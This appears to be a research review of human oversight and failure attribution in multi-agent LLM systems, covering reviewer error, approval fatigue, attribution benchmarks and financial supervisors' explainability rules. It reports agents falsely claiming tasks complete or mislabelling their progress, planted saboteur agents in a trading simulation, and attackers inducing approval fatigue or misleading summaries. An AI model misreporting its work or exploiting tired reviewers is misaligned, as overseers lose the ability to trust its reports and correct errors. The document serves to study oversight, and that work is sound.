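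The researchers then built an interface around the checklist, linked each item to the relevant part of the record, and tested it on answers from GPT-5. Overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new interface and 73 per cent with the old one. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the old interface. The new interface helped them find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

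When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The sample is small, and the estimate of this effect barely excludes zero. One likely cause is the checklist's green ticks. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported it as met. Participants could also use the web freely and often redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences that would matter to a busier reviewer.

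### What made people look harder

Some changes did help people notice mistakes. In a later experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated every price before they learned that a model existed. Those who then saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than people who saw it in the earlier experiments. In another experiment, a note pointed out that certain apartments had unusual layouts, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. A program that finds faulty steps could similarly show people where to look in an agent's record, if its warnings were accurate enough.

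Committing to an answer first does not always keep people from abandoning a right one. Everyone in the fact-checking study committed first, but people who saw the system's steps still gave up right answers more often than those who did not.

Reviewers' knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than their practice with AI. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 Python programmers used a coding agent that sometimes delivered a function with a hidden defect. These functions passed the supplied checks, which the instructions had warned covered only basic functionality. Participants missed 43 of the 71 defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers caught 57 per cent, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. The study included only six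 beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that a bank should choose reviewers who know lending well over those who know the AI software well.

People who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who missed one. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the figures don't prove that slower reading catches more defects. They do indicate that effective review takes longer than people tend to spend on it.

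Seeing the agent fail made participants more attentive, but only briefly. In some tasks the agent's code failed the checks, with a comment explaining why. When the next task had a hidden defect, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks differed, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. If the finding holds up, a single good result may be enough to make a reviewer less careful, and an agent that is usually right will produce many good results in a row.

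Professionals do more than read the finished record. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use agents. The developers set controls in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it as it worked and reviewed the result afterwards. The interviews show where experts spend their effort but do not measure how many errors each practice catches.

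Asking a person to approve every action, as in the plan-then-execute study, can also cause approval fatigue, in which people get used to confirmation prompts and approve actions without looking at them. A session with six jobs is too short to reveal this problem, but Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both warn of it, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, limits confirmation requests to actions with real-world consequences. It also requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email and declines some high-risk jobs. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit tired reviewers by deliberately causing approval fatigue or by getting an agent to present harmless-looking summaries.

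## Tracing a failure to the step that caused it

Reviewers of an agent's plans and answers will miss some errors, and the damage may appear months later, when a borrower defaults or a tax office rejects a return. Designers of decomposed systems promise that an investigator can then go through the written steps and find the one that went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step from the full record of a failed run. Santos could do it for the tax agents because a program supplied the right answer to every subtask. Investigators rarely have those answers, so most studies test whether a language model can find the step from the record.

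### Why the first visible error may not be the cause

Suppose a bank grants a loan that it should have refused, and the record contains these steps:

1. The debt agent reads a bank statement and writes down a debt of €4,000. The real figure on the statement is €40,000.
2. The payment-history agent looks up the wrong customer number, gets an error message and repeats the search with the right number.
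3. The affordability agent divides the debt by a yearly income of €50,000 and reports a ratio of 8 per cent.
4. The last agent recommends granting the loan because the ratio is low.

The failure began in step 1, which looks normal to anyone who doesn't open the bank statement. An investigator would probably notice the error message in step 2 first, but the agent recovered from that error and it didn't affect the result. The ratio in step 3 is wrong, although the agent divided correctly.

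*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses the field's usual definition of a decisive error, which is the earliest error whose correction would turn the failure into a success if the earlier steps were unchanged and the later ones were run again. In one of its examples, a team of agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Tracing the answer back to its source would lead to the program's output, which was correct.

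In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the first failure from which the agents never recover. They counted 295 failures in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks, and 68 per cent of the runs had at least two. In one run, they disagree with earlier annotators about which step was decisive, because the agent in charge recovered from the mistake the annotators had labelled by giving the job to a different agent. The run could no longer recover only after an agent later made up a file path.

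### The Who&When benchmark

The dispute concerned a label from Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 and that most later studies use. It has 184 runs in which teams of agents failed without anyone planting a fault. Human experts labelled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Automatically generated teams produced 126 of the runs, which average 9 steps, and Magentic-One produced the other 58, which average 29. Zhang and colleagues' best methods identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time.

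Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave part of the benchmark to five commercial models that were not far behind the best of late 2026:

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
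| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages imply only 28 long runs, so a single run changes a score by 3.6 points and the ranking means little. The gap between the agent and step columns is much larger than 3.6 points. Each agent acts many times in a long run, so a model can correctly identify the web-browsing agent as the one at fault without identifying which of its ten actions caused the failure.

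Some of the shortfall comes from the labels, because a model cannot match every label when experts disagree about which step caused the failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators who knew such systems well labelled failed runs independently before discussing them. Their agreement was 0.72 on the agent responsible and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Barke and colleagues' annotators, who had shared guidelines, scored 0.89 on a similar scale, so a precise definition may help.

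Zheng and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick out the faulty step. On the short runs, the small model Qwen 7B identified the faulty step at most 14.3 per cent of the time when prompted, while a probe of the same model identified it 47.6 per cent of the time. They conclude that the model contains information about the faulty step that it doesn't express in its answers. The comparison is uneven, though, because the probes were trained on labelled runs and may have picked up patterns in the benchmark, such as where mistakes tend to occur.

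### Better methods and planted faults

Guo and colleagues had a model examine the handoffs between steps, which located failures more accurately than simply asking it. The model first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. For up to two of these sources per step, it then judges whether the agent used the source faithfully, misread it, accepted something unverified or passed on an existing error. It uses these judgements to pick the decisive step, but may overrule them. Estimating the dependencies alone made little difference, while judging how agents had used their sources added 2.4 to 3.4 points in the four sets of runs where the researchers tested this separately. The complete method found the right step in 54.0 per cent of the short Who&When runs and 31.0 per cent of the long ones, against 50.0 and 24.1 per cent when the same model just read the record and answered.

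Scores are much higher when researchers plant the fault. The successor benchmark *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injecting a failure, so the step that caused the failure is known. Guo and colleagues found that step in 80.9 per cent of the planted Magentic-One failures, compared with 31.0 per cent of the same system's natural failures. Run length explains part of the gap, since their score on planted failures fell to 56.1 per cent in runs with more than seven agent steps. Planted faults probably also stand out more. When the method flagged an agent's decision as a likely source of error, it was the decisive error 59.5 per cent of the time in the planted runs and 11.9 per cent of the time in Who&When. In practice, accuracy is likely to be closer to the figures for natural failures.

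In 636 of 811 planted runs, the orchestrator's notes revealed the injected step. The notes included the orchestrator's original instructions, and the injected step was the only event that didn't match them. Guo and colleagues removed the notes before testing.

Barke and colleagues generate rules that a program or a model can check at each step. For example, when a shop agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, their system counted the options in the shop's data and found a different number. On failed customer-service runs, adding the violated rules to the record raised step accuracy from 29.9 to 42.7 per cent. On Magentic-One it rose only from 32.6 to about 36 per cent. The checks can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. In one run, the agent in charge falsely assumed that a PDF had downloaded, but the checks flagged a much later block by a safety filter, and the system diagnosed the filter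 as the cause.

Other teams report further gains. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reached 72.3 per cent accuracy in identifying the agent and 50.0 per cent in identifying the step by removing irrelevant parts of the record before a model judged it. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failed runs that had been replayed with corrections or caused by planted faults. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18 points. All the methods compared in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) are still markedly worse at identifying the step than the agent.

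### Agents that audit their own team

In most of these studies, one outside model reads the whole record. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, ask the agents that did the work:

1. A separate model reads a description of the system and lists every component where a fault could begin, including data feeds, machines and people.
2. Each agent reviews its own work and what it saw of the others', and names any suspects.
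3. The agents read one another's reviews and question each other.
4. Each agent votes in private and can accuse several components or none.
5. A program adds up the votes.

The researchers compared the full procedure with shortened versions and with a single evaluator. The evaluator used the same model, read the complete record and answered once. An answer counted as correct only if it named all the faulty components and no others.

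One test used TradingAgents, a share-trading system with twelve agents: four analysts, three researchers, three debaters who argue about risk, a risk manager and a trader. In each session, one agent produced a plausible but faulty contribution, and the others carried on with it. The market analyst described a rising share as falling, the fundamentals analyst reported invented revenues, or the news analyst made up a scandal. Alternatively, the "bull" researcher undermined the case for buying that it was supposed to make, the cautious debater argued for maximum exposure, or the risk manager overrode a consensus to reduce risk. Each model faced each of the six faults 17 times, for 102 sessions per model.

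| Model | Single evaluator | Vote from the record alone | Vote after own review | Vote after reading all reviews | Vote after questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 37.3% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

The agents did best when each reviewed the session and voted independently. The two stronger models scored 49 points lower when the agents read one another's reviews. The cause was a harmless oddity in the sessions, where the data feed supplied company results from after the simulated date. Many agents mentioned this in their reviews, and after reading each other's, they added the fundamentals analyst to their votes alongside their own suspect. The true culprit often still received votes but no longer came first. Sharing reviews made the agents' errors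 correlated. With DeepSeek, the votes were never unanimous before sharing and were unanimous in 55 per cent of sessions afterwards.

The same oddity misled the single evaluator. GPT-OSS 120B blamed the fundamentals analyst in 68 of the 85 sessions in which another component was at fault. It scored 33.3 per cent because it traced two of the six faults correctly every time and missed the other four every time.

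After independent reviews, the agents identified the bull researcher's fault in at most 24 per cent of sessions. The researcher's report still looked like an argument for buying, though a weak one, and nothing in the record directly contradicted it.

### Combined faults

The researchers combined faults in a simulated clinic where three agents plan robot-assisted walking therapy for children. They did not do this in the trading system because its sessions were already close to the length that the models could handle. In the clinic, a fault could come from the doctor, the chief of rehabilitation, the physiotherapist, the robot's sensors or a pushy parent. The test had five single faults, nine pairs and one case with all five, each repeated ten times per model. The figures below are calculated from the published counts.

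| Model | Evaluator, one fault | Evaluator, several faults | Independent votes, one fault | Independent votes, several faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32% | 10% | 86% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58% | 19% | 64% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 30% | 4% | 58% | 17% |

Combined faults were harder for every method. The evaluator was especially poor at tracing faults to the doctor, whose report starts the process. It found the exact fault in 3 of 180 sessions involving the doctor, usually attributing the fault to someone later in the process or reporting no fault.

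However, the comparison favours the agents. The vote-counting program is given the number of faults and selects that many components, while the evaluator has to infer the number. This mattered a great deal for DeepSeek on TradingAgents, where its agents often flagged several components at once. The evaluator also answered only once, while the independent votes used 14 to 23 times as many tokens in the trading sessions. A fairer comparison would use an evaluator that answers as often as the agents do and takes the majority answer, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's comparisons of teams and single agents suggest.

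The advantage was smaller on natural failures. On 121 short Who&When runs, independent votes identified the right agent in 48 to 55 per cent of cases, compared with 31 to 41 per cent for the evaluator. Most of these teams have three agents, and picking one at random would be right about 36 per cent of the time. The procedure identifies a component but not a step, which matters less in systems where each agent acts only once.

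### Can a step report its own progress?

Tracing a failure to a step relies on what each step recorded at the time, including statements such as "customer verified" or "task complete". Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested whether agents get such statements right in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*. Using an existing customer-service test with simulated customers, they told the agent to end every message with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or complete. A program determined the correct label by replaying the conversation and reading the state of the simulated system.

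Eleven models did the full set of telecoms tasks. Four of them usually left out the label for the current stage. Among the other seven, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labelled the stage correctly over 90 per cent of the time before acting and nearly 90 per cent after finishing, but only 6 to 12 per cent mid-task. In the models that were weakest mid-task, most of the wrong labels named a stage that the agent had already left. An investigator reading such a record would think the agent had not yet changed anything, when it had already altered the customer's account.

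GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem and often called finished tasks unfinished. It was right at every point mid-task, but this error reduced its accuracy at the end to 48 per cent. These figures don't account for the formatting it wrapped around its replies, which a strict program would have rejected.

A second test used scripted scenarios to control what changed. The researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and told it that another system would do the remaining step. The rate of false reports that the task was complete rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent, though the task was just as unfinished as before. Decomposed systems create both conditions at every handoff. The experiment made the two changes together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

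A good result doesn't mean the record is accurate, either. One GPT-5.5 run solved the customer's problem although both of its mid-task labels were wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend checking progress reports against independent evidence of the task's state wherever it exists, such as the booking database rather than the agent's statement that it made the booking.

### When there is no answer key

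Someone has to know that a run failed before attribution can begin. The researchers in these studies hid the right answer from the judges but gave them only failed runs. Guo and colleagues' method always picks a step, and the vote count in POIROT always picks a component, so both would pick one even in a run with no errors. They therefore cannot find the wrong determinations that passed every check in the tax pilot.

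When a run is known to have failed, the record is most useful for finding steps that contradict their own sources. A reader can find such errors, like the misread birthplaces and the miscounted T-shirts, without knowing the right final answer. But the record has to include the source itself, such as the bank statement or the program's output, and not only the agent's summary of it. Errors of judgement, like the bull researcher's half-hearted case, may not contradict any source.

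An investigator can then use a model's verdict as a place to start reading. On long runs, the models that Zheng and colleagues tested identified the right step at most 39 per cent of the time, so an investigator who read only that step would usually miss the cause. The models identified the right agent more often, 57 to 82 per cent of the time. Reading the whole run is feasible for a few important cases, because Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours for 170 runs.

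No study has compared how easy finely divided and undivided systems are to diagnose. Shorter runs are easier to diagnose, which counts against adding steps. But an investigator has less to search when each agent has a single, well-defined job. On MetaGPT, a pipeline of specialised roles, Guo and colleagues' method scored 65.4 per cent both for identifying the agent at fault and for identifying the step, presumably because knowing the role there nearly always identifies the step.

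An investigator can also use the definition of a decisive error to test a step without an answer key, if the system saved each step's inputs. In the loan example, the investigator could replace €4,000 with €40,000 and run the later steps again. The ratio would then be 80 per cent, and the last agent would probably refuse the loan. Because a model's answers vary, the investigator would need several reruns with each figure. A consistent difference would show that the figure changed the decision, but the bank would still have to judge whether the new decision was right.

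## What financial supervisors ask firms to explain

An asset manager may have to account for a trade even when nothing has gone wrong. Before the system trades, reviewers have to judge whether it is sound. Later, an auditor may ask why it bought a particular share, a client may ask what it is doing with their money, and a supervisor may ask who is responsible for it. One set of written scores and reasons will not serve all of these people equally well.

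### What binds an asset manager in late 2026

Little of what supervisors have published on explaining AI is binding. The most detailed discussion is in *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The paper gives its writers' own views. It reviews guidelines from five countries on model risk, the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability. The others imply it, for example by expecting boards to understand the models and developers to document the models' logic and limits.

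Three US agencies have since replaced the American guidelines in that review. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly in April, is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. The agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it would not cover a team of language-model agents even at a large bank. The consultancy CRA reported in July, in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information on generative AI and AI agents.

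In *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, gave what it called "initial guidance" to firms that use AI to serve retail clients. The underlying duties are binding because they come from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. MAS guidelines set expectations and do not have the force of law. Firms should meet the expectations on board oversight and risk assessment from October 2027. They should meet those on transparency and explainability by October 2028, the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports in *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*. MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

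### Four questions about one share

In the invented record from the stock-picking system, a maker of factory machines had a final score of 59 and ranked 23rd out of 100, high enough to be bought for a portfolio of 50 stocks.

| Purpose of the explanation | Who asks | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Validating the system before use | Reviewers independent of the developers | Do shares that score 59 tend to do better than shares that score 45? |
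| Reconstructing a decision | An auditor or supervisor | Why did the system buy this share that day? |
| Informing a client | An investor | Why do I own this, and does it suit me? |
| Assigning responsibility | The board or a supervisor | Who answers for the purchase? |

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish global explainability, which concerns a system's general behaviour, from local explainability, which concerns a single output. Developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, while a customer who wants to know the reason for a credit decision needs a local one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues criticise most existing requirements for not distinguishing between audiences.

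### Validating the system

The US agencies divide validation into three parts: assessing the model's design, including its assumptions and data; comparing its outputs with what happened; and monitoring it once it is in use. They also want "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with expertise, independence and enough standing in the firm to get the model changed. The guidance excludes agents, but an asset manager could follow the same steps for them.

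A large collection of records is much more useful to a validator than a single one. The Japanese system scored 100 companies a month for 27 months, so each run of the backtest produced 2,700 sector scores, each based on four analyst reports. From these, a validator could estimate how much weight the sector agent usually gives each analyst, which does not appear in its output. The validator could also look for low scores that came with very positive reasons. Decomposition has an advantage here because a system that recorded only the final score would allow neither check.

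The records do not show whether high scores lead to high returns. To find out, the validator needs market data from a much longer period than the backtest covered.

The validator also can't examine how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the model behind all seven agents. In a 2024 British survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from other companies. Supervisors disagree about how firms should handle such models. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that firms may have to validate them with the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it, a standard that hardly any commercial language model could meet. MAS expects firms to weigh a third-party tool's transparency and explainability before adopting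 it, according to the Straits Times article *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

The usual approach to model risk makes explainability requirements harder to meet. Firms rate each model's risk partly by its complexity and apply stricter requirements to riskier models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it.

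### Reconstructing a purchase

According to *ESMA issues guidance on the use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Dillon Eustace, ESMA expects firms to record their decision-making processes, data sources and algorithms, any later modifications, and clients' complaints. An auditor can learn from such records what happened without learning why, so keeping them is a separate task from explaining decisions.

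The invented record lists who said what and why, but it has no date and no input values. The auditor can check the technical agent's remark that "momentum over six months is strong" only if the firm also saved the momentum figure. A firm would need to store the date, the model version and its settings, and the exact prompt and data for every agent. It also has to decide how long to keep these records. India's central bank proposed that banks and lenders keep model records for a fixed ten years, but its final guidance lets each firm set its own policy, according to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*.

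With a complete log, the auditor would know which agent gave which score, when, and on which inputs. Two things would still be unclear.

One question is whether the stated reasons determined the scores, which is the faithfulness problem that Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn supervisors that even an appealing explanation from a reasoning model may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

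The other question is whether the system would buy the share again, since the agents' scores vary from run to run. If a rerun gave the company 57 instead of 59, it might fall from 23rd to 27th, where the system would not trade it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Swiss supervisor FINMA, which objects that nobody can critically assess results they can't understand, explain or reproduce.

A firm can measure this variation by rerunning the decision, say, 50 times. If the share reached the top 25 in only 31 of them, chance played a large part in the purchase, and the written reasons would not show this. The best time for the reruns is the day of the decision, because the vendor may later withdraw the model.

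Reruns can also test the reasons. Among the techniques that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe, SHAP divides credit for an output among the inputs. Applied to the sector agent, it could work as follows:

1. Run the agent with every combination of the four analyst reports, from none to all four. This makes 16 combinations.
2. Repeat each combination ten times and average the scores. This takes 160 calls for one company.
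3. For each report, calculate how much the score changes when it is added, averaged over every order in which the four reports could arrive.

The four results add up to the difference between the score with all the reports and the score with none. If the technical report accounted for most of that difference and the quantitative report for almost none of it, the sector agent's written reason would probably be misleading, because it also cites good margins.

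Such results have limits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that small changes in the input can produce very different explanations and that there is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. An agent may also behave differently when a report is removed than when it has all four.

### Telling the client

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that recent AI policies call for firms to tell customers when AI is involved, explain simply how it contributes to a decision, and offer a way to complain. For people without technical training, they suggest a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have altered the result. A bank might say that it would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000.

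Explaining what would have changed a decision works well for loans because the applicant learns what to change. An investor can do little with the knowledge that the system would have skipped a share if the company's cash flow had been worse. The law also treats the two cases differently. Under the EU's data protection regulation, people have the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan is a typical example, while picking a share for a fund is unlikely to count.

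A firm could easily turn the sentences in the record into a letter telling the client that the share price has risen steadily and orders are strong, although cash flow is shrinking. The letter would leave out the direct cause of the purchase, which is that 77 other companies scored lower. If nearly every other company had scored above 60 that month, the system would have bet against this one, even with the same score of 59 and the same "mildly positive" comment. An accurate explanation has to mention the ranking, which isn't in any single company's record.

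The investor also cannot learn whether the share suits them, because all seven agents assess the company or the economy and none considers the client's goals or how much loss they can bear. ESMA expects firms to act in the client's best interest when they use AI, so someone has to judge suitability outside the chain of agents and record that judgement there.

### Naming the person responsible

Under ESMA's statement, a firm's management body remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, according to FX News Group's *ESMA issues guidance to firms using AI in investment services*. MAS takes the same view of AI that a firm buys from others. MAS also expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI systems, listing approved uses and the people accountable for them, according to The Straits Times.

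The trading record names no people. Its "portfolio manager" is a language model given that title in its prompt, and a careless reader could mistake it for an employee. The firm can use the record to find out which component went wrong and who maintains it. To assign responsibility, the firm also needs to know who approved the system, who chose to hold 50 shares, and who could have stopped the order.

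Managers can't escape responsibility by saying that nobody understood the system. India's central bank explicitly tells lenders that they remain accountable for the outcomes of models they buy, even when the provider withholds information. Managers therefore have their own reasons to want a good explanation or a substitute for one.

### What can stand in for an explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let firms use some models that fall short of the usual standard of explainability, provided the shortfall is limited and the model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. Firms would also need safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the model gives consistent results, ongoing monitoring, and circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme situations.

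The Japanese system would not qualify on its published evidence, since it performed worse than a simple index fund after adjusting for risk. The researchers also didn't compare it with a plain rule such as buying the shares that had risen most. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that some experts doubt whether complex models are generally more accurate.

Outcome testing is the most direct replacement, because a firm can see whether decisions turn out well without knowing the reasons for them. It works best when there are many separate decisions and their results are known soon. A trading strategy takes longer to test. By the approximation used earlier for the Sharpe ratio, a strategy with a true ratio of 0.90 needs about five years of monthly returns before the estimate is typically two standard errors above zero, and the firm would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

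Limits such as a cap on each position, or a rule that halts trading after a 10 per cent loss, protect the firm even if the system performs badly or nobody understands why its agents chose a share. When a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the US agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. India's central bank dropped a proposed requirement for a "kill switch" and left such controls to each firm.

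Firms can also give the complex system a smaller role. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, whose guidance Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, suggests that insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and refine traditional models. Similarly, an asset manager could rank shares with a simple formula and have the agents raise objections. The formula would fully explain the ranking, and a person would decide which objections to accept.

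Most of these proposals include human approval. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (July 2026) reported that agents in areas such as wealth management could soon face more safety checks before carrying out a task. If a system trades once a month, a person could realistically review every trade, since ten minutes on each of 50 shares comes to a little over eight hours. Deciding what to base a refusal on is harder. If the reviewer has only the agents' own scores and reasons, approval depends on the explanation it is supposed to replace. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones. A reviewer who also has the original filings and prices, the rerun results and the authority to cancel the order is much better placed to catch a mistake.
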